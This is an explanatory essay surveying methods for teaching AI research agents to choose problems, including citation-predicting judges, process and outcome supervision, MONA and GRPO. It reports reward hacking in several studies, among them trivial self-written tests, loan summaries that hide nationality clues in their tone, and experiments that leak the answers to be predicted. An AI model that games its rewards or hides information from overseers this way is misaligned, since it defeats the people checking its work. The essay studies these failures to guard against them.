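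The win rates come from three language models voting on which of two imaginary papers would get more citations, and nobody carried out the ideas. The vote was right 84.4% of the time on real papers, but those describe finished work, whereas an invented abstract can describe a method that wouldn't work. Scientific Thinker's reward came from a model that was asked the same question in the same words, so Scientific Thinker may have learned to write abstracts that language models pick, which would be a form of reward hacking. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact and suggest implementing some of them.

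### Adapting a judge to one researcher

Citation counts combine the judgments of many people, but two good researchers may want different things from a project. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared judge for quantum computing research and then adapts it to individual researchers. The judge scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity.

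Later evidence helps train the shared judge. A "student" model scores old proposals using only what was known when they were written. A "teacher" model also has the finished papers, their results and other researchers' responses, and uses these to identify why the student's scores were wrong. The teacher then revises the student's written instructions without revealing any particular proposal's outcome, and the student's weights stay fixed. For example, the student often gave top marks for novelty to new arrangements of known techniques, so the teacher reserved the top mark for a new building block. Fan and colleagues keep a revision only if it improves the student's results on other proposals.

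The next step is to turn the scores into a preference. Write x for the differences between two proposals' scores and w for the weight given to each criterion. The judge computes

U = w · x + adjustments from conditional rules,

and prefers the first proposal if U is positive. Suppose the first proposal scores two points higher on novelty and two points lower on generality. A researcher who weights novelty at 0.6 and generality at 0.2 gets U = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and prefers it. One with the opposite weights gets −0.8 and prefers the other. To adapt the judge, Fan and colleagues adjust the shared weights to fit a researcher's choices and add personal rules for patterns that the weights can't explain.

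Seven quantum researchers each made 15 choices for adaptation and 10 for testing. The adapted judge scored 0.693, where 1 is perfect and more confident choices count for more. The best competing method scored 0.642, and a language model shown the researcher's 15 choices scored 0.479. As in Tong and colleagues' tests, a method had to choose correctly with the two proposals in both orders. The formula always reverses its answer when the proposals swap places, so it can't lose points for inconsistency as a prompted model can.

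The shared judge scored 0.680 before adaptation. Personal weights left the score almost unchanged at 0.679, and personal rules raised it to 0.693. With only 70 test choices, the total gain from adaptation equals about one more correct choice. Removing the hindsight training lowered the final score to 0.670, but this difference is also too small to be sure of.

Access to later evidence made a bigger difference when the student had to predict which of two proposals was better overall, raising the score from 0.533 to 0.667 in a test with a smaller model. But the correct answers came from a panel of three language models that had also seen the later evidence, so the result shows that the student learned to agree with better-informed models, not with people or scientific outcomes.

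Two researchers judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five, which made individual differences easier to see. A shared judge can't match both people when they disagree, but the adapted judges matched both on three of those five pairs. Over all ten, the score for one researcher rose from 4 to 8, while the other's fell from 7 to 6. Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers explore proposals ranked either by the adapted judge or by a model that had read the same history of choices. When researchers engaged more with one of two competing proposals, it was the adapted judge's pick 68% of the time. This result is useful for a recommendation system, but people can enjoy exploring ideas that would make poor projects.

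*TIGER* (2026) trains a reward model on one researcher's ratings, then uses it to train an idea generator for that researcher. The generator might help the researcher find projects they care about, but it would also reproduce their blind spots.

### Fashion, prestige and writing style

A judge that predicts acceptance or citations may have learned what a field rewards rather than what research is worth doing. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) treats forecasting impact as a task related to, but distinct from, taste and does not try to rate models' taste as high or low.

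Fashion is probably the hardest influence to remove. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) examined the internal features that help predict whether a paper will be highly cited. Some represented the type of paper, such as a survey, and others particular emerging technologies. Surveys attract many citations without necessarily containing a new idea, and fashionable keywords make a paper easier to find. Tong and colleagues addressed this with 245 pairs of papers, matched by topic using numerical representations of their titles and abstracts. Training still helped, so the judge wasn't relying only on broad subject, but it could still have favored papers that used a currently popular method.

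Prestige affects both kinds of verdict. *Reinforcing Prestige* (2026) found that astronomers cite a journal more when they are publishing in it. *Towards a Sociology of Sociology* (2026) found a sharp increase in the *American Journal of Sociology*'s bias toward people from its own university, Chicago. The journal is in the top tier of the sociology labels used to train the journal-tier models. Where a paper is published also depends on where its authors chose to send it. According to *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), researchers at more prestigious institutions prefer higher-ranked journals, and men prefer higher-ranked journals than women at similar institutions and career stages do.

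Neither group's models saw authors' names, but they could still learn which subjects and methods are common at famous institutions. Tong and colleagues therefore tested 541 pairs of papers that shared an author, a computer scientist, and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. Across this test and the one matched by topic, training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, compared with 13 and 19 points for the same two models on the main test. The tests may differ in difficulty, but the smaller gains suggest that author, institution and topic explain some of the original improvement but leave much of it unexplained. The same-author test is still an incomplete control, because the two papers can have different co-authors and appear in different journals.

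Writing style matters more for the citation judge, which reads the original abstracts. The management team removed much of the style by having one model rewrite every article as a pitch, though the pitches kept the original terminology. When the team cut the pitches to 40 to 60 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell from 55% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model had apparently learned something about the central idea, while the smaller one relied heavily on framing and detail. *TIGER* also passes each idea through a neutral rewriter before scoring it.

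Citations also reinforce themselves, since researchers find papers through other papers' references. A small early advantage, perhaps from a well-chosen keyword, can become a large one. Matching papers by date gives them equal time to collect citations but doesn't remove this effect. The effect could grow if many researchers used the same judge to choose projects, because they would make its predictions come true by writing more papers on the topics it favored and citing one another.

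The judge's success with review scores and online attention is only partly reassuring, because reviewers and journalists may follow the same fashions. But the measures aren't interchangeable. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), six other measures of a paper explained about 74% of the variation in citation impact but only 17% of the variation in journal impact. Developers who train on different measures are therefore choosing somewhat different standards.

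These controls show that models learn more than names and broad topics, but they don't show that the rest is scientific merit. None of them compares a favored idea with the results of trying it.

### What recordings would have to add

These results weaken the case for using keystroke-level data to teach models to evaluate ideas. Models learned to predict a field's verdicts fairly well without observing anyone at work. The main training runs for all eight social sciences took 72 hours on a single A100 chip and cost about $80 in fees. A developer who wants to use recordings to improve problem choice should first show that the recordings add something to a model trained on public verdicts.

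A model's own research process may add little to its evaluations. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents proposed inexpensive experiments based on a recent paper and forecast the results. Although the agents had done their own reading and searching, their forecasts weren't measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the plans. This comparison tested only a model's process, and an expert's may contain more that is worth learning.

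The case for recordings is stronger for choices that nobody judges publicly, such as whether to stop a run after twenty minutes or repeat it with a different random seed. An evaluator can also choose only among ideas already proposed, and Zhong and colleagues found that models often struggle to turn a problem into a concrete approach. A recording might show how experts do this, whereas an abstract gives only the approach they chose.

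## Process supervision, or grading the agent's own steps

Process supervision, which grades the steps the agent takes, is another way to teach choices that nobody judges publicly, such as when to stop a run. It differs from training on process traces, which record the steps an expert took.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to learn how to investigate a small model whose error has stopped falling. A recording would show that the researcher stopped the run and restarted it with a lower learning rate. With process supervision, the agent would investigate the problem itself and an expert would grade what it did:

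| Agent's step | Grade | Expert's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plots the error and finds that it has been flat since step 2,000 | Good | Establishes what happened |
| Concludes that the data must contain duplicates | Bad | Nothing has tested this yet |
| Spends four hours filtering the data | Bad | A one-hour run with a lower learning rate would test a likelier cause |

The researcher never blamed the data without evidence, so her recording contains no example of that mistake. Grading the agent's own steps covers whatever mistakes the agent makes. DAgger also covers the learner's own mistakes, but in DAgger an expert corrects them by supplying the right action. With grades, the agent learns only that its action was bad, so it has to find a better one by trying alternatives.

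Some of the confusion comes from the research literature. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used "process-based" for both imitating human-written solutions and learning from human grades. Both give a model information about its reasoning, but imitation needs an expert to do the task, while grading needs an expert to judge somebody else's attempt.

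### How grades become rewards

Training can involve millions of attempts, too many for people to grade, so people grade the steps in a sample of attempts and the developer trains a process reward model to predict their grades. An outcome reward model predicts only whether an attempt's final result is right.

A developer can generate many solutions to a problem and use a process reward model to choose among them. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplying these probabilities gives the solution's score. A three-step solution scores 0.81 if its steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, but only 0.29 if they have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3, because a single bad step can ruin a solution. The developer keeps the solution with the highest score.

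The other use of the reward model is to train the agent by rewarding steps that score highly. This is riskier, because the agent may learn to produce steps that the reward model overrates. A solution generator that isn't trained on the scores can produce such steps only by accident.

### Two comparisons in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based training on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among right answers, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions and then chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

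| Training | How the model chose a solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows, outcome rewards and imitation led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained only on answers more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because raters often disagreed. For example, the 11.4% would be 4.8% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 18% if one rater was enough.

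The last two rows isolate the effect of step grades, which was small. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human step grades 85% of the time, but with its training labels only 77% of the time. This likely explains the small effect, since the model had apparently learned to check the steps already, perhaps because this is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not happen in other fields, where bad reasoning can more easily lead to a good result.

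About six months later, OpenAI found a much clearer advantage for step grades on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human grades on steps from 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. They mostly showed people wrong-answer solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because those revealed the model's mistakes. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each grade about 2.6 times as useful.

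The process reward model, built from GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions, and process supervision still did better. They attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which step caused a failure. Most attempts at a hard problem fail somewhere, so learning that another one failed is not very informative, while a step grade shows where it went wrong.

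Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues found little difference because they had far fewer grades. But Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to select solutions, not to train the model that generated them, so their experiment doesn't show whether the grades would have stayed reliable if a model had been trained to score well on them.

Their labeling instructions defined a step as "positive" if it was correct and made progress, and "neutral" if it was correct but made none. In an early phase, labelers worked through solutions one step at a time, and many solutions got stuck in neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". The scoring method that worked best counted neutral steps as good, so the reward model mainly detected errors. That is enough to choose among finished solutions to a mathematics problem, but a grader meant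 to teach research taste would also have to judge progress, because a research agent can spend its entire budget on sound experiments that reveal nothing important.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) showed how much a model could learn without step grades. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using only simple rules that checked its final answers and their format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero also began checking its work and trying alternatives, although nobody had graded these habits.

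DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for setting them aside. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Models may grade steps poorly, and human grading doesn't scale to training like R1-Zero's, which involved about 5.3 million answers that could each run to thousands of words. Third, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes a lot of resources. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, and said its failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

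All three problems are probably worse in research. A "step" could be a command, an experiment or a month's work, and it may take weeks to find out whether it was a good one. DeepSeek's alternative is also harder to use, because it depends on a reliable way to check the final answer.

DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning when final answers weren't enough. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a model to find flaws in mathematical proofs, added a second check to catch flaws that the first model had invented, and rewarded another model for writing proofs that passed. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so grading it requires judging the argument. Much research also has to be judged this way, but unlike a proof, it may depend on an experiment whose result is still unknown.

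### Step rewards for agents

Interest in step rewards has grown as agents have taken on longer tasks. A single reward after hundreds of actions gives little information about any one of them. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), most of the recent work tries to provide frequent step rewards without having people grade the steps.

A simple way to combine both kinds of reward is to add them, as *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) does. Its reward model grades each action several times, based on what happened immediately afterwards. The action's reward is the average grade plus the final result. If an attempt fails and scores 0, a useful step with an average grade of 0.8 still earns 0.8. Earlier work that *OpenClaw-RL* builds on found that this combination consistently worked better than rewarding only final results in computer use, text games and coding.

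Some methods infer step rewards from final results. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention, or how heavily it weights earlier text, to trace which steps it relied on when writing its final response, and gives those steps more of the credit or blame. This improved scores in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, and reduced the agent's interactions with the simulation by 29.9%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) had a model grade every step of a solution before predicting whether the answer was right. The training rewarded only the final prediction, but the model also got better at finding faulty steps, with just 3,200 training solutions.

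These methods make better use of results, but they still need them. They can help an agent learn that its third experiment was the important one in a successful project, but if a project failed through bad luck, they can't teach the agent that it was worth attempting.

Grading against a written rubric avoids some of this dependence. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains agents that search for information and write reports. For each item in the rubric, a step earns credit for evidence the agent had not already found. Repeating a sensible search therefore earns little, which addresses the problem of correct but useless steps. A model with 8 billion parameters came close to the average performance of much larger commercial models. However, it is easier to judge whether a search found new evidence than whether an experiment will be worth running.

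### COGTRL and machine-written reasoning

*COGTRL* (Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues, 2026) came closest to combining step grades with traces of scientific reasoning. Its model receives a research goal and constraints, such as developing an eco-friendly, self-healing coating for use at sea. It then alternates between writing a short "cognitive trace", which explains what to do next and why, and writing a step of the proposed method. Each step can draw on all the traces and steps before it.

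Kumbhar and colleagues knew of no dataset of scientists' real reasoning traces, so they had GPT-4o write the traces for their training data. They took the goals, constraints and methods from 4,990 papers, and GPT-4o wrote reasoning that could have led to each method. Models then picked the best of three versions. GPT-4o was given the method the researchers had chosen but no record of the options they rejected. Its traces are therefore plausible justifications written afterwards, and such explanations can be unreliable even when they come from the person who made the choice.

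After training two 3-billion-parameter models to imitate this material, Kumbhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the traces and steps on six criteria each, such as causal logic for traces and feasibility for steps. With the grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the total reward was

R_total = R_step + γR_uplift + λR_struct,

where R_struct rewards the correct format, and γ and λ set the weight of each term. The uplift term is meant to encourage reasoning that leads to better steps:

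R_uplift = R_step × σ(R_trace − 0.6).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5. If the steps score 0.8 and the traces score 0.9, the uplift is 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46. If the traces score only 0.3, the uplift falls to 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.34. The uplift is therefore highest when both the traces and the steps score well. But the formula doesn't test whether a trace improved a step, since a good step that follows an irrelevant trace still gets the full uplift if o3-mini scores the trace highly.

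COGTRL's judge grades individual steps, but training combines the grades into a single reward for the whole attempt. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this penalizes good steps in failed attempts and reinforces bad steps in successful ones.

Kumbhar and colleagues tested the models on goals from 50 AI papers and 50 materials science papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as agents with internet access, scored only the method steps:

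| Training | Llama, AI | Llama, materials | Qwen, AI | Qwen, materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 38.0 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Imitation without traces | 42.4 | 45.8 | 43.1 | 46.2 |
| Imitation with traces | 45.8 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Reinforcement without traces | 48.5 | 50.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| Full COGTRL | 52.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 53.2 |

Adding traces to imitation raised the scores by an average of about 2 points. The full method beat reinforcement without traces by about 4 points and scored about as well as untrained models with 70 billion or more parameters. Removing the uplift term lowered the scores by almost 3 points. Claude Opus 4.6, with no special training, was still well ahead at 63.9 and 62.5.

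Much of the gain seems to come from reasoning immediately before each step. When the trained COGTRL models skipped their traces during the test, their average lead over models trained by reinforcement without traces fell from about 4 points to 1. Models that learned to write all their reasoning first, then the whole method, did no better than those trained without traces. How much the content of GPT-4o's traces mattered is therefore unclear. A useful control would be to train a model to write ordinary reasoning before each step, with no example traces, and reward only the steps.

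Model judges scored the tests using the same six criteria for steps that o3-mini had used in training, so the trained models may partly have learned to write plans that language models score highly. Kumbhar and colleagues also found an improvement with a different rubric, and four graduate students preferred COGTRL's plans in 71% of comparisons. The results suggest that learning to give reasons helps a small model write more convincing plans, but nobody carried out the plans to see whether they led to better research. The results also don't show whether real traces would help more than invented ones.

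### Approving a step before its results are known

Some alignment researchers favor process supervision mainly because they think it is safer. The research organization Ought made an early case for it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts judging actions in hindsight, by their results, with judging them in foresight, by whether they make sense. Engineers judged the James Webb Space Telescope in foresight, expecting it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having launched many similar telescopes first.

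Ought gives two reasons for judging steps by foresight rather than by results. Foresight can guide long-term work, including alignment research, whose results are hard or impossible to collect. It also leaves no measure of results for an AI system to game. The main difficulty is dividing a long task into short pieces that people can judge separately. Ought also admits that training on final results can almost always raise any single measure of performance, which would pressure developers to train that way.

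Grading each step isn't enough to prevent gaming, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the total of present and future rewards. An agent may therefore accept a lower grade now in order to earn higher ones later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest expected value of

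r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T,

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead uses

r_t + A_t,

where A_t is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still make long-term plans, but training rewards a plan only if the overseer can see why it is promising.

Suppose a research agent has to choose a benchmark and then develop a method that scores well on it. The overseer gives an easy benchmark 0.5 and a more informative one 0.8. The agent can later earn 0.9 on the easy benchmark but only 0.4 on the informative one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favors the easy benchmark, 1.4 to 1.2. MONA trains the choice of benchmark on the overseer's score alone, so it favors the informative one.

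Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in a programming task. A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and another if the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write valid but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, even though both versions were graded the same way.

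The overseer's approval must not depend on the action's later effects. In another task, a model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to lend using only the summary. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide clues in the tone of its summary, but MONA did not. The problem returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The requirement rules out many easily obtained step rewards, including those from *AttnSR*, which uses final results to assign credit.

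A MONA agent can still use the result of one experiment to choose the next. But if an overseer wrongly thinks an experiment is pointless, the agent gets no extra reward for running it when it succeeds. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players until they recognized it as brilliant. MONA would probably never teach an agent such a move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for current systems, whose reward hacking people can still mostly detect. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as a persuasive but misleading proposal.

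Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the loss in capability could be much larger. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, he argues that a highly capable AI restricted in this way might be unable to accomplish anything significant. His argument depends on his view of how such systems will work, which he admits may not apply to language models. He also points out that each "step" results from thinking that the overseer may never see. An overseer who approves a proposed experiment may know little about how the agent arrived at it.

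OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that grading a model's individual steps improved its results in mathematics. But the company did not know whether this would hold in other fields. Its graders had the final answers and could check whether each step was correct, whereas an overseer of research has to predict which steps will be useful.

### Graders who already have taste

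Grading a research step before anyone knows its outcome takes research taste, so step grading can teach an agent taste only if the graders already have it. OpenAI screened its mathematics labelers by requiring them to agree with researchers at least 75% of the time on solutions with known mistakes. No comparable answer key exists for choosing research problems. The safety researchers in *TASTE* initially agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time.

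Grading still has advantages over recording the same experts. Researchers often recognize a clever experiment they would not have thought of, so an agent trained on their grades could make better choices than they would. Graders can also take more time. A researcher who decides in thirty seconds whether to stop a run could spend an hour judging the same decision for a training set. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could consult a prediction market or commission a whole research project before approving an action, as long as nobody uses the action's real outcome.

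Recordings of experts could help build the graders, especially logs of their sessions with agents. When a researcher interrupts an agent's plan and tells it to check the baseline first, she is grading the plan as bad and offering a better alternative, often with a reason. Her silence doesn't count as a good grade, though, since she may not have read the plan.

Recordings of researchers working alone could instead supply rubrics. The strongest experts in *TasteVal* measured how much scores varied between identical runs, which suggests the criterion "estimates random variation before trusting a small improvement". In *AdaPRA* (2026), a supervising model can write and run code to check such criteria while a data science agent is still working. A rubric also exposes far less private information than the recordings behind it. However, it can contain only what someone has put into words, so it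 will probably teach good experimental habits better than it teaches a sense of which ideas are promising.

A developer could also grade an agent's steps by comparing them with an expert's. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets a model reason in its own way, then rewards it according to how closely the text of its action matches the expert's. So far the "expert" has been a stronger model, but human traces could take its place. Matching text is a crude measure of judgment, though. If a training run stalled at a learning rate of 0.01, "restart with a learning rate of 0.001" and "restart with a learning rate of 0.01" are almost identical as text, but the second would repeat the failure.

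Before training an agent with any of these graders, a developer could hide the results of finished projects from the grader and check whether the choices it prefers turned out better. This would be a stronger test than agreement with experts, although it would cover only options that somebody had tried. A grader that passed might still fail during training, when the agent starts searching for steps that the grader overrates.

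## Outcome-based reinforcement for research agents

Outcome-based reinforcement needs only a way to score the final result, such as the accuracy of a model the agent has trained, so it doesn't require graders with taste. Because the agent learns from its own attempts, it could in principle learn to make better choices than any expert, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. A developer could also repeat the training on new tasks as a field changes, whereas recordings of experts go out of date.

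### How results become rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is widely used. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Tong and colleagues used GRPO to train their citation judge on short answers, but a research agent's attempt can take hours.

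Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix the small model whose error has stopped falling. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 1 for how far the error falls:

| What the agent did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the learning rate, saw little change, then found and removed duplicates in the data | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| Removed duplicates without checking whether there were any | 0.6 | 0.45 |
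| Lowered the learning rate and stopped there | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| Trained the same model for longer | 0.2 | −1.34 |

The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Roughly, GRPO multiplies the log-probability of each action by the advantage of its attempt, then adjusts the model to increase the total. This makes actions from the first two attempts more likely and actions from the last two less likely. The process resembles imitation learning, except that the agent imitates its own better attempts and moves away from its worse ones. *DeepSeekMath* also penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, much like the penalty the Minecraft model needed.

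The advantages depend only on the relative scores, so they would be the same if the four scores were 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. Differences that small could easily come from random variation between identical runs, in which case training would reinforce lucky runs as strongly as skillful ones.

### One score for hundreds of decisions

The second attempt in the table was a poor investigation that happened to work, but training still reinforces it. If the first attempt included an hour spent on a useless plot, training would reinforce that too. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same value, so a single score applies to hundreds of decisions.

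This evens out over enough attempts, because useless plots turn up in bad attempts about as often as in good ones, but the number needed can be large. If one good decision raises the final score by a tenth of the standard deviation between attempts, reliably distinguishing its effect from chance would take about 1,600 attempts with that decision and 1,600 without it. This is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem, because training draws on the same attempts to adjust many decisions and can work without reliable evidence about each one.

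Some developers add a value function, a second model that predicts the final score partway through an attempt. If it predicts 0.4 before an experiment and 0.7 afterwards, training credits the experiment with the increase, even if later mistakes bring the final score down to 0.5. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes an agent that searches for sources and writes reports, argues that without a value function, training is more likely to reinforce "accidentally high returns". But predicting from a research project's first few steps how it will turn out takes taste, just as grading the steps does.

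### The cost of an attempt

At TasteVal's limit of 40 H100 hours per attempt, a group of eight attempts would use 320 H100 hours for one comparison, and training may need thousands of comparisons. Projects closer to the work of a leading laboratory need far more compute. OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark for developing large models, lists sample tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100 hours per run. Eight attempts at the smallest of these would take 46,520 H100 hours.

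The simplest way to reduce the cost is to use shorter tasks, which developers can create in large numbers. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) uses a language model to turn public datasets into machine learning tasks and check that they run. It uses the tasks to collect examples for imitation, but similar tasks could supply rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement on 30,509 tasks from 147 environments, many of them in scientific research, machine learning and finance. But an agent that trains only on short tasks may learn to prefer ideas that improve results quickly, including some that stop working on larger models.

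Another option is to predict an experiment's result instead of running it. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) proposes getting rewards from a world model, which simulates how the agent's environment would respond. Each attempt could then use far fewer resources, but the agent would learn to do well in the simulation, including where the simulation is wrong.

### Predicting which idea will work

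Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of such predictions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of ideas that AI papers had compared on the same benchmarks, and had a model predict which idea in each pair had won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended.

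Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 51% to 77%. An answer counted only if the model picked the same idea when the order of the pair was swapped. Putting the names of famous laboratories on the losing ideas barely changed the results. As with the journal tiers, writing out reasoning first didn't help. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain its predictions and trained it on the explanations that led to right answers, but it reached only 48% accuracy.

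They also had five researchers with relevant experience judge each of 45 pairs. The researchers' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the model. The difference is only seven pairs, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain. Even counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised the researchers' accuracy to just 60%. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction and might have done better with more time.

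The most relevant test used 35 unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated, that researchers had carried out for an earlier study. The model was 63.6% accurate on these. Wen and colleagues suggest using it as a reward model for training idea generators. That would take far fewer resources than running every idea, but a generator could exploit the model's errors, as with process reward models. A safer use is to have the model choose which ideas to run, and to reward the generator only for the results.

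### Rewarding ideas by running them

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained Qwen3-30B to propose improvements on two problems. The first was to pretrain a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes on eight chips. The second was to improve the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using one chip. Qwen described each idea in words, and a coding model implemented it and ran the experiment.

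The reward was the trained model's accuracy in the mathematics problem and 1 divided by the model's error in the pretraining problem. Ideas that failed to run got zero. Each update compared 256 ideas for mathematics, using 256 chips at once, or 128 ideas for pretraining, using 1,024 chips.

Training raised the average reward but did not clearly improve the best idea in each batch. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, and the average pretraining reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. The number of pretraining ideas that made one of two simple changes (swapping one standard component for another, or averaging recent versions of the model) rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 of 128 by the end.

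Even the improved averages were worse than the results of the original code, which gave 48.0% accuracy in mathematics and a pretraining reward of about 0.307. Much of the training may therefore have taught Qwen to avoid ideas that fail to run. Ideas that came from longer reasoning failed more often, and Qwen's reasoning became shorter during training.

This is a predictable result of rewarding each idea separately. Suppose safe ideas always score 0.49, while one in twenty bold ideas scores 0.70 and the rest score 0.40. Bold ideas average 0.415, so training favors the safe ones. But a laboratory that tested 50 bold ideas would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that scores 0.70. Si and colleagues briefly tried to preserve variety, for example by penalizing similar ideas, but stopped when they found no clear early gains.

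They had more success with a search that involved no training. Over ten rounds, they showed Claude and GPT-5 models the results of earlier ideas and asked for new ones. The best mathematics result was 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% from the best student in a Stanford class that worked on the same problem. In pretraining, the best idea reached a target error in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the original code and 2.1 for the best human solution. A model can therefore use results to improve its choices within a project without any change to its weights. But because these models were stronger than Qwen, the comparison doesn't show that search is better than reinforcement.

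Reinforcement has also beaten the best human result on at least one problem. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, which continues training a model while it works on a single problem. It made a low-level program used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The strategy itself wasn't new; the engineers who had set the problem judged it "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

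### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a particular risk when only the result counts. Several times while Si and colleagues were developing their pretraining problem, an idea changed the small model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. Its error then fell sharply even though it had learned nothing useful.

Training can reinforce cheating even when the agent doesn't intend to cheat. If one idea in a batch happens to leak the answers, it will probably get the highest score, and training will make similar ideas more likely. Si and colleagues prevented this by fixing the evaluation settings and testing each model with a function that predicts one word at a time, with no access to later words.

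*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes more general precautions against cheating by a model trained on coding and other tasks. Its developers check each task, audit the model's attempts and test the scoring against deliberate attacks. Such precautions are easier to design when cheating breaks a clear rule. In research, some ways to inflate a score, such as rerunning an experiment, look much like ordinary work.

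### Faraday

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that have no single right answer. Faraday gets a paper with one results figure removed and has one hour on a seventh of an H200 chip to reproduce the experiment behind the figure, often on a smaller scale. It can give coding work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on a much larger model.

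Falck and colleagues call replication an underspecified problem because a paper leaves out much of the research that led to it. Faraday has to work out the missing details and decide which parts of the experiment to keep when there isn't time to run all of it. Falck and colleagues argue that existing agents have trained mostly on well-specified problems, and that replication is a first step toward research in which even less is specified. They also say that nobody recorded the process that produced the original figures, so no model could have learned it from its training data.

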